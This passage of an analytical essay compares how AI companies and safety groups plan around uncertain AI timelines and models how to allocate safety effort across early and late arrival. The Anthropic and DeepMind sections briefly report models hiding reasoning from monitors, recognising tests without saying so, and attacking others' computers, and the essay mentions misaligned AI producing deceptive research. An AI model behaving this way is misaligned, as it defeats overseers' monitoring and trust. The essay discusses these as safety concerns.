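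p > L / (E + L)

If L is three times E for a car company, the company should plan for early arrival only when p is above 75%. If E is three times L for an alignment group, the group should plan for early arrival whenever p is above 25%. The two could agree that early arrival has a 40% chance and still be right to make opposite plans. The formula leaves out the option of dividing effort between the two plans.

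These ratios are invented, and the real ones could be very different. E includes only the harm that a better plan would have prevented. If AI arrived in six months and no research could help by then, E would be small however bad the outcome was. L grows if a group spends all its money and exhausts its staff by an early date, because it then fails much as Argo did. One group's mistake matters less if others have prepared for the other case, so the asymmetry is clearest for the field as a whole.

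### What carries over

The record of driverless cars is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. The delay came partly from vigilance, from the small computers in cars and from the fact that driverless cars could not speed up the research behind them. A forecaster who adds ten years to every AI timeline because Waymo was slow ignores how AI differs on these points. The gap between a good demonstration and a dependable system also applies to AI doing work that people cannot easily check, but the number of years it took to close that gap in cars does not predict how long AI will take.

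The lessons about organizations depend much less on the technology. A safety group that plans around a single forecast year runs the same risk as a car company that did, and its funders can lose patience just as a parent company can. It also needs milestones that distinguish real progress from a good demonstration, and a way to keep its knowledge if a project ends. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use forecasts to prepare for several possible futures and to decide beforehand which observations would change the plan.

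Advice about spending needs the most adjustment. In the earlier example, a car company that halved its spending improved its chance of lasting until launch. A safety group that halves its spending also makes its funding last longer, which helps if AI comes late, but it will have finished less work if AI comes early. It therefore cannot judge a budget only by how long the money will last.

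## How AI companies and safety groups have committed to dates

Since 2023 OpenAI has set deadlines for safety research and AI capabilities, while Google DeepMind has favoured safety measures it could use at short notice. Anthropic planned around how hard alignment would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, decided that researchers would probably not finish alignment work in time and began campaigning for a halt to AI development.

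### OpenAI's four-year team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive "this decade" and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

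The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. The team would test its methods by deliberately training badly behaved models and checking that the methods could catch them. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and admitted it might fail, but gave no probability.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so people to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

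Five of these people thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence in the company. Another recalled that the team had faced the shortage from the beginning.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had broken the literal terms of its promise by May 2024. One person told Kahn that nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year until a large final allocation. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still been on schedule. The promise also covered alignment work by other teams. But OpenAI closed the team that was its main bet, and Kahn found no sign that the promised computing power was coming.

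Even on the most generous reading, the commitment was smaller than it seemed, because the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the same amount would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

### The research intern

OpenAI's next well-known dates were for AI capabilities. In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target.

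The system still needs a lot of supervision. By mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that OpenAI's research staff worked. But OpenAI reports that a human stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company's definition of an intern sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, so planners can learn little from the target alone about how much work the intern can do unaided.

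The March 2028 target falls eight months after Superalignment's old deadline. OpenAI still hopes, as it did in 2023, that an automated researcher will help solve alignment. Under the earlier plan, such a system would have finished the main work by July 2027, but the company now does not expect to have a full AI researcher until the following spring. The two systems may not be exactly equivalent, since the 2023 plan needed only an alignment specialist. OpenAI's September announcement gives no new date for solving alignment itself, and the company writes that it "cannot assume" safety work will keep pace with capabilities.

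### Google DeepMind's anytime approach

Google DeepMind published a safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025 without setting a deadline. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, were "highly uncertain" about timelines but thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They planned mainly for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

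Because such AI might come soon, they wanted an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that a developer could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. (Computer scientists call an algorithm "anytime" if it can give a usable answer whenever someone stops it.) They therefore concentrated on measures that fit the way companies already train AI:

- To prevent misuse, developers test each model for dangerous abilities. If they find any, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use it and protect it from theft.
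- To stop a model from acting against its developers' wishes, they use other AI systems to help people check its answers during training.
- In case that training fails, they treat the model like an employee who may be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

The tradeoff is that Google DeepMind's approach may offer weaker theoretical guarantees than other research could. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, but they doubt the other research will be ready in time. They also leave for later the new risks that superintelligence might bring, a problem OpenAI had given its Superalignment team four years to solve.

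Splitting a long project into stages can be worthwhile even if it makes the work less valuable overall. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived, and work finished after that is worth nothing. A five-year project that produces all its value at the end keeps 0.9⁵, or 59%, of that value on average. If researchers can split it into five yearly stages of equal value, the average rises to 74%, because the early stages are usually finished in time. Splitting the project is therefore better unless it reduces the value of the work by more than about 20% (0.59 / 0.74 is 0.80). Staging suits work such as better monitoring, which can arrive in parts, more than a mathematical proof that a system is safe, which may be worth very little until the last step.

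The approach does not require forecasting a date, but it still assumes that AI will not make a sudden large leap when developers add computing power and research effort gradually. Shah and colleagues accept that progress could become very fast once AI does much of the research, in which case they might hand more of the safety work to AI too. But if one new model were far more capable than the last, developers could face problems they had never had a chance to test for.

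### Anthropic's portfolio

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic described a research portfolio organized around three possibilities for how hard alignment would be. In the optimistic case, existing training methods would be nearly enough. In the middle case, avoiding a catastrophe would take a major scientific effort. In the pessimistic case, nobody could make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic's most useful contribution would be to gather evidence of that and warn the world. Since the company did not know which case was true, it wanted research that would help in several of them.

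A plan like this can still work if its date is wrong, but it needs some estimate of the timeline. A problem that needs ten years of work is moderately difficult if AI is 20 years away and nearly hopeless if AI is three years away.

One of Anthropic's long-term bets was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how the team's priorities had changed over the previous year. The team had set out to explain fully how neural networks work, but now puts more effort into research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

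Lindsey's reasons are problems that already exist. People can often catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's team also has to investigate real incidents, including cases where AI systems attacked other people's computers. Finally, a complete explanation of a neural network has proved very hard to reach.

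*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools. One copy of a model translates the model's internal numbers into an English description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped its staff find cases where the model had recognized a test without mentioning it. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and Lindsey does not consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be the main defence.

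The 18 months are a limit on how long the team will usually wait for results, not a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2040 could still support the change, because the tools are useful on current models. Lewis Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had already described a similar move away from full explanations in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

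Anthropic sets dates for some of its safety work. In February 2026 it promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an automated method for finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October 2026 as the date it finished, nearly three months early. Anthropic had specified the test in advance and stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, which is vague but more than Ford or GM gave investors with their launch dates.

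### MIRI tries to gain time

MIRI had worked on alignment for much longer than these companies. According to a MIRI strategy update, it focused from 2013 on the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, and from 2017 to 2020 on more practical engineering. In 2023 it decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop development of the most advanced AI. The release of ChatGPT had made officials and the public more willing to discuss the risk of extinction. MIRI now wanted the major powers to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better, and believed that "nothing less" would prevent disaster.

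This argument depends only on the belief that alignment will take longer than building the AI, which could be true whether the AI is five years away or 25. The other organizations tried to fit their research into whatever time they had, while MIRI wanted to increase that time.

MIRI has kept to this position. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reports that MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years and has stopped saving for retirement as a result. His book with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became a bestseller in September 2025, and a congressman held it up in Congress the following January (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign that was also due to run in cinemas.

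MIRI has won attention, but governments have not agreed to the halt it wants. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubts that the advertisement will persuade newcomers, because it neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would be dangerous. One reader of MIRI's original announcement expected the new strategy to fail politically and to discourage people from doing technical research. If alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI thinks, that lost research will be the strategy's main harm, although MIRI did keep a smaller research programme.

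### How these commitments compare with the car companies'

| Commitment | Public date | Who can withdraw the resources | What is usable if the date is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo AI and Cruise | 2021 (Ford); 2019 (GM) | Parent companies | Some staff and software |
| Superalignment | July 2027 | OpenAI's management | Published research and experienced staff |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI's management | Agents that its staff already use |
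| Google DeepMind's anytime approach | None | Google | Protections for current models |
| Anthropic's interpretability work | None; results mostly within 18 months | Anthropic's management | Tools for checking current models |
| MIRI's campaign | None | Donors | Public awareness and political contacts |

Superalignment depended on a parent company as much as Argo and Cruise did, but OpenAI closed it with about four fifths of its time remaining. Ford, by contrast, kept paying for Argo until ten months after its target year had ended, and GM kept paying for Cruise for almost five years after its own. By most accounts, Superalignment lost a competition for computing power inside a fast-growing company. A safety team inside an AI company can therefore lose its resources even when everyone there still expects powerful AI soon.

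Computing power is especially easy to take away because other teams can use it immediately. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to those models for one type of training fell by 59%, and about 85% of what was freed went to other models. A promise of computing power is much more useful to a safety team if it specifies an amount for each quarter, because the team can then tell early whether the company is keeping it.

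MIRI has to keep raising money, though it has no parent company that could shut down its campaign. At the end of 2024 it had reserves for about two years, according to a summary of its year-end update. Without new donations, it would have spent most of that money by now.

OpenAI and Anthropic met the two public targets that were less than a year away, and OpenAI abandoned the work toward its four-year goal. Three cases are too few for a general rule, and companies choose which targets to announce. Still, the people who set a one-year target will usually be there to finish it, whereas leadership and strategy are likely to change over four years.

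A plan without a date can't miss a deadline, but it is harder to check. Kahn could investigate Superalignment because OpenAI had published a percentage. Google DeepMind's anytime approach has no deadline, so nobody can tell from the calendar whether the company is behind. The company could make the approach testable by publishing how many days it would need to put each protection into use, and then holding drills.

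Research results stay useful longer than most of what the car companies built. Cruise's permits were worth almost nothing once GM left, but anyone can still read Superalignment's December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. MIRI's work could hold up less well if AI arrives late. MIRI would have more time to persuade governments, but people who remember a warning about the next ten years may stop listening once that time has passed.

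## Arguments for working on short or long timelines

The likeliest timeline is not necessarily the best one to prepare for. Someone might think that transformative AI is probably more than a decade away and still work on the early cases, because effort could count for more there. Most people who argue about this accept the same rule. The value of a plan is the sum, over all possible timelines, of the probability of each timeline times the plan's leverage in it, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if that timeline turns out to be true:

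value = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early and a 75% chance of arriving late. A year of work aimed at early arrival does 4 units of good if AI arrives early and none otherwise, so it does 1 unit on average. A year of work aimed at late arrival does 1 unit of good if AI arrives late and none otherwise, so it averages 0.75. The early work is the better choice even though it will probably be wasted. People disagree mostly about how much good each kind of work would do, which nobody can measure.

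### A master's degree, with and without leverage

Trevor Levin, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies the rule to a career choice in *Timelines to what?* (2026). He asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some come before transformative AI and others after it. He takes his shares from Ryan Greenblatt and weights them by leverage.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
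|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

Levin imagines someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective until 2036 and make no difference after that. Without the leverage weights, the degree scores slightly higher, at 63 (1.4 × 45) compared with 60 (15 + 25 + 20) for going straight to work. With the weights, going straight to work scores 87 and the degree scores 61.

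The result depends almost entirely on a guess about how much greater leverage is before 2029 than in the following eight years. If the ratio is above 1.2, the student should skip the degree. Levin's estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and he warns that his multipliers may be totally wrong.

### The theory in 2014 and 2015

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out many of the considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Ord argued that people are nearsighted about distant threats. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

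Other work, such as recruiting people, improving one's own skills and correcting a field's direction, is more valuable when done early because it has longer to produce results. Ord thought it might be ten times as valuable. He therefore advised people to spend the next decade mostly on building up the field and to leave most of the detailed research for later. He was relying on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which was then more than 25 years away.

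Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gives a reason to do more of the research early. It assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the work done. One more year of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work the problem will ever receive. If AI comes soon, r is small, because there are fewer years to work in and fewer people have joined, so each extra year adds more to the chance of success.

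He called AI within 20 years "soon" (S) and AI in the 50 years after that "later" (L), and compared the value v of a little extra work on each:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case and n measures how well people can target the work today. Cotton-Barratt collected five to eight guesses for each ratio from researchers at his institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

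His second model counts only growth, assuming that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in all the work done so far is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. Adding 1% to the smaller field is easier, so the ratio becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where h is the work already done. The median guess for the last term was 3, which makes the ratio 0.66 and work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable.

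Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The first model also gives anything from 0.12, with the lowest guess for every input, to 153, with the highest. The logic of diminishing returns is much more reliable than the figure of 3.3. Ord accepted this logic in a note added to his essay, writing that it "can be a large effect".

### Reasons to favour short timelines

The most common argument for working on short timelines is still that they are neglected. If AI arrives in 2028, only people who already work on safety, or can start almost at once, will have helped, whereas by 2040 governments and large companies may have spent years on the problem.

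A second argument for working on short timelines is that the near future is easier to predict. Someone preparing for 2028 can be fairly sure which companies will build the AI, roughly how they will train it and who will be in government. In his essay on broad timelines for Forethought, Ord notes that by 2035 different companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and the main techniques could be new, so he advises people planning for late arrival to rely less on the details of today's world. The argument helps only if near-term work addresses the right problems, and these can change quickly, as they did for monitoring that relied on models' written reasoning.

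Some people also expect most of the danger to lie in short timelines, because a rushed world will be less prepared. Whether this favours early work depends on how high the risk is. Effort usually matters most when the outcome could go either way. In a common model, a little extra effort changes the chance of disaster q by an amount proportional to q × (1 − q):

- An optimist who puts the risk at 30% on short timelines and 5% on long ones gets 0.21 and 0.05, so effort does about four times as much on short timelines.
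- A pessimist who puts it at 99% and 60% gets 0.01 and 0.24, so effort does about 24 times as much on long timelines.

Two people who agree that early arrival is more dangerous can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

The last argument is for doing urgent projects first, because it is easier to switch from urgent projects to slow ones than the other way round. Early work also trains people who can move to other problems later. These are good reasons, but they assume that the slower projects will lose little by waiting.

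### Work that needs serial time

Some work needs serial time, which a group cannot shorten by adding people. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI gives a simplified example in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into pieces that each take five years, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years. If AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If somebody's research brings AI two years closer, the 25-year pieces would not be finished in time, even if that research also completed the other 900 person-years.

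Soares puts theoretical work in the slow group because people may need years to find the right concepts. Studying the behaviour of existing models is easier to divide among people. A commenter objected that all his examples of slow work came from mathematics and theory, while engineering can speed up greatly with enough people, as it does in wartime. The reply was that engineers can divide up a problem only once somebody knows what solving it would involve. In 2014, Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

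The argument for switching later is weaker for projects that need serial time, mainly those of moderate length. At the 10% yearly chance of arrival used earlier, a five-year project has a 59% chance of finishing before AI arrives if it starts today, and 48% if it starts in two years. For a 25-year project, the chance falls only from 7% to 6%. The delay matters much more for the five-year project because AI is more likely to arrive in years five to seven than in years 25 to 27. The 25-year project is so unlikely to finish in time that a two-year delay hardly matters, unless the project is worth vastly more.

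The same limits could also slow AI progress. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that even after AI automates research, a weak limit on how much research can happen in parallel would slow explosive technological growth, and a strong limit would prevent it. AI could ease these limits, for example if its ability to choose experiments improves much faster than people's does. People who think alignment research cannot be hurried therefore have reason to consider whether the same may be true of the research behind more powerful AI.

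### Slow projects and compound growth

In March 2026, Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that AI safety specialists may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, and so undervalue projects that take five years or more.

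His main example is the five-year book described earlier, which keeps 80% of its value if AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first. It is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project. If the chance of being too late is 50%, the book keeps half its value and has to be at least twice as good. Ord thinks it is fairly common for a person's best option to be several times better than the second best, so many slow projects would pass even the harder test. (Both figures leave out the extra leverage of early work, which raises the bar further.)

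Slow projects can also grow. In 2009, Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He also describes how AI governance grew in a decade from an idea he didn't understand into a field with hundreds of practitioners. He remembers both examples because they succeeded, and a fair estimate of how often slow projects grow would include the organizations and fields that never did.

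A simple test shows when growth is worth waiting for. Suppose a group can do research now or spend a year recruiting, which would make it larger by a share g. If AI has a chance h of arriving during that year, recruiting gives the better expected result when

(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1

A 20% chance over five years is about 4.4% a year, so the group needs to grow by more than 4.6% a year. A 50% chance over the same period is about 13% a year, which requires growth of more than 15%. Effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by between 10 and 25% a year, according to Forethought's January 2026 research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. That whole range is above 4.6%, but only the upper part is above 15%.

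Growth in funding can also reverse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that the movement's funding grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, to about $46 billion. More than a third of that was expected to come from people behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Without their contribution, the growth rate was about 24%. Even with the higher estimate, the study concluded that funders should probably have been spending more at the time.

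### How much a good outcome is worth

In their January 2026 note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor add a consideration that most earlier arguments left out. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. The benefit of safety work is therefore the reduction in takeover risk times the value of a future without a takeover.

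They compare three dates for AI that fully automates AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimate four probabilities and multiply them. Each estimate assumes no AI takeover and success on the rows above it. In the last row, 1 means that an almost ideal future is nearly certain.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by a handful of people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80%, 87%, 80% |
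| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 99%, 97%, 96% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 20%, 14% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 35%, 42%, 40% |
| All four | 0.21, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

(The note gives Taylor's last figure as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16. The comparison between 2027 and 2035 is unaffected.)

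Taylor's totals are roughly four to five times MacAskill's, but both rate 2035 highest. Taylor's value for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. They round this to 30 to 50%, so work on short timelines must reduce takeover risk by that much more to do as much good as work aimed at 2035. By Taylor's estimates, cutting the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 is worth 0.0027, and matching that in 2027 takes a cut of about 1.3 points.

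The choice also depends on how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if their work could reduce risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much there as in the 2035 scenario.

MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to different people:

- Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. Trained people will be scarce if AI comes soon, so each one's contribution could easily be 30 to 50% larger.
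- Funders should look more toward 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years, because new groups need time to hire and train. On longer timelines, AI may also improve more gradually, giving funders a period in which they can pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can still control.
- People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, should tentatively focus on 2045. Their work matters only if there is no AI takeover, and more time makes that likelier.

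MacAskill and Taylor call this a "rough research note" and several of their numbers "illegible guesses". They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 highest. They are more confident that the value of success depends on the date.

The low value for 2045 depends heavily on Taylor's assumptions about China. She gives China a 10, 30 and 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and puts the resulting risk of rule by a handful of people at about 50%. For an American lead, she puts that risk at 22, 10 and 7%. If China's risk were the same as America's and nothing else changed, the totals would be 0.22, 0.31 and 0.20. The total for 2035 would still be the highest, but 2045 would be almost level with 2027. Readers who reject the assumption about China can therefore still accept the advice to funders, but they have less reason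 to avoid work on very long timelines.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

The formula used so far gives a project no value if AI arrives before it is finished. Nesov (2025) disputes this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He expects people to hand some alignment research to AIs once they are capable of it, and he argues that even a very incomplete theory would help people tell the AIs what to pursue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement. Nesov thinks this applies especially to theories of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, which might otherwise take people decades to make useful.

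His argument changes the formula. If an unfinished project keeps a share s of its value when AI takes it over, it is worth

V × [(1 − F) + F × s]

where F is the chance that AI arrives first. With F at 50%, a project keeps half its value if s is zero, 55% if s is 0.1 and 75% if s is 0.5. One commenter guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, which implies an s of about 0.1. At that value, the prospect of handing work over hardly changes the decision.

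Other comments gave reasons why s could be low:

- Someone has to choose the project. AI companies will control most of the computing power and may not spend it on a theory their managers don't respect. Outsiders could use publicly available models, unless companies keep the strongest ones to themselves.
- The AI may not be trustworthy. A misaligned system could produce alignment research that looks sound and isn't, and people would need a way to check it.
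- The theory may be wrong, in which case it could send the AI in a bad direction.
- Each hour on an unfinished theory is an hour not spent on current systems or policy.

A commenter also pointed out that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work is just as valuable if timelines are short. That is a reason to ask for evidence about s, though it doesn't show that Nesov is wrong.

If Nesov is right, researchers should change how they work as well as what they work on. They should write down their reasons for each step, so that others can continue the work, and develop ways to check results they did not produce. They can leave the programming until AI makes it easy. A half-finished proof with clear aims and tests is much easier to hand over than intuition that one person has built up over ten years.

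### What the evidence of late 2026 changes

The estimates by Ord, Levin, and MacAskill and Taylor all date from the first half of 2026. By November, as described earlier, one group of forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Anyone who accepts that forecast has to change several of the inputs to those estimates.

The largest change is in p. In Cotton-Barratt's models, "soon" meant before about 2035. If AI by then is now as likely as AI in the following 50 years, p rises from his 0.22 to 1. With his other inputs unchanged, work on early arrival comes out ahead by 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second, so their results no longer conflict. But those other inputs are 11 years old, and early arrival is less neglected than it was. The models also can't help anyone choose between planning for 2027 and planning for 2035,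 since both count as "soon".

MacAskill and Taylor's comparison still works for that choice. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, it is better to work on the earlier date, even if that work cuts takeover risk by 23 to 35% less than work on the later date. Their advice to researchers therefore becomes stronger, but their advice to funders becomes weaker because money left unspent when AI arrives may come too late. Even so, there are no more trained people to hire just because a forecast has changed. Funders can now buy some research labour from AI, but only for well-defined tasks that people direct and check.

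Short timelines most weaken the case for relying on compound growth. If there is a 35% chance that the anticipated AI will arrive in little more than a year, a group would have to grow by 54% in that time to justify recruiting instead of doing research. At 65%, it would have to nearly triple. Five-year projects do somewhat better. They keep at most 35 to 65% of their value, so they have to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as the quick alternative. Only an exceptional book or theory could meet that standard.

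The evidence for Nesov's argument is now mixed. AI systems already carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person days, so researchers can hand some work to them. But METR's November tests, described earlier, suggest that AI is still weak at the open-ended, conceptual work that Nesov most wants to hand over.

The arguments about diminishing returns and about doing urgent work first hold under almost any forecast. Some of the case for slow projects does too, because even a 65% chance of arrival before 2028 leaves a 35% chance of a longer wait. People's circumstances also matter. A researcher at an AI company can test next month's model, while a student who will finish training in 2030 can do little about an arrival before 2028 and has good reason to prepare for a later one.

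## A research portfolio tested under early and late arrival

A funder with many grantees can divide its budget among projects that mature at different speeds, so it does not have to bet on one arrival date. An invented example shows how to choose the division and what the funder would lose if its forecast were wrong.

### The example

Transformative AI could arrive within 3 years, in 3 to 10 years, or later. These cases are defined in years because labels such as "short timelines" change meaning. Forethought points out that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant 10 to 20 years, which many people would now call long.

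The funder can pay for quick work that is ready within a year, for five-year projects, or for training people and building up the field. The table shows how much good each would do if it received the whole budget. The numbers are invented and already include the extra leverage of early work.

| Work | AI within 3 years | In 3 to 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick work | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Five-year projects | 0 | 4 | 6 |
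| Training and field-building | 0 | 2 | 9 |

If the funder gives the three cases probabilities of 30, 40 and 30%, the expected payoffs are:

- Quick work: 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.0
- Five-year projects: 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.4
- Training: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.5

The funder pays for the best projects first, so returns diminish. Assume that a share x of the budget produces √x of the full payoff, so a quarter of the money produces half the payoff. For work with expected payoff m, a little extra money adds payoff at the rate m / (2√x). The funder can gain by moving money among the three kinds of work until this rate is the same for all of them, which happens when each share is proportional to m².

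The squares are 9, 11.56 and 12.25, which add up to 32.81. The best shares are therefore about 27% for quick work, 35% for five-year projects and 37% for training.

With probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, the expected payoffs become 4.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and the shares about 74, 15 and 10%. If a funder holds this mix and the 30/40/30 forecast is right, the value is

3.0 × √0.745 + 3.4 × √0.151 + 3.5 × √0.105 = 5.04

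The best mix would have given 5.73, so the funder loses 12%. The opposite mistake also costs 12%.

The next table adds a later forecast of 10, 30 and 60%, which is roughly what Ord's estimates imply. Each entry is the share of value that a mix loses if the forecast at the top of its column is right.

| Mix (quick, five-year, training) | 30/40/30 | 60/30/10 | 10/30/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 35, 37 | 0% | 12% | 5% |
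| 74, 15, 10 | 12% | 0% | 30% |
| 6, 37, 57 | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Equal thirds | 0.2% | 9% | 7% |
| All quick work | 48% | 14% | 75% |

A moderately wrong forecast does little damage as long as the funder pays for some of each kind of work. Putting all the money into quick work loses 14% even when early arrival is likely, because the last dollars spent on it do very little good. Splitting the money into equal thirds does well partly because the invented payoffs happen to be similar in size.

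### What drives the result

The payoffs matter about as much as the probabilities. The next table keeps the 30/40/30 forecast and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Quick | Five-year | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 35% | 37% |
| Quick work does twice as much good if AI arrives within 3 years | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Quick work keeps more of its value later (4 and 3, not 3 and 1) | 40% | 29% | 31% |
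| Five-year projects are worth 2, not 0, if AI arrives within 3 years | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| All payoffs after 10 years fall by half | 43% | 33% | 24% |

People disagree about several of these inputs. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, which would favour the third row. He said this in a reply to Ord that the careers organization 80,000 Hours read out in an interview with him. The fourth row resembles Nesov's argument that AI could take over unfinished research.

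The square root, which represents diminishing returns, matters even more. If returns did not diminish, the funder should put everything into the work with the highest expected payoff. On the 30/40/30 forecast, that is training, but it beats five-year projects by only 3.5 to 3.4. Moving three percentage points of probability from late arrival to the middle case would switch the entire budget to five-year projects. With diminishing returns, the same change moves no share of the budget by more than about three points. An all-training budget would also lose 63% of the possible value if the 60/30/10 forecast were right.

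Many small groups do face returns like these, or even rising ones. A five-person team cannot run a training programme with a tenth of its time. Such a group should usually specialize and leave the balancing to funders who can see the whole field. Ord gives similar advice in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks people with a rare chance to rise in government or build an institution should often keep going, and researchers who are useful now should continue their work. But he guesses that about half of the plans that would otherwise do the most good in the 2030s should give way to shorter ones.

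### Minimizing the worst regret

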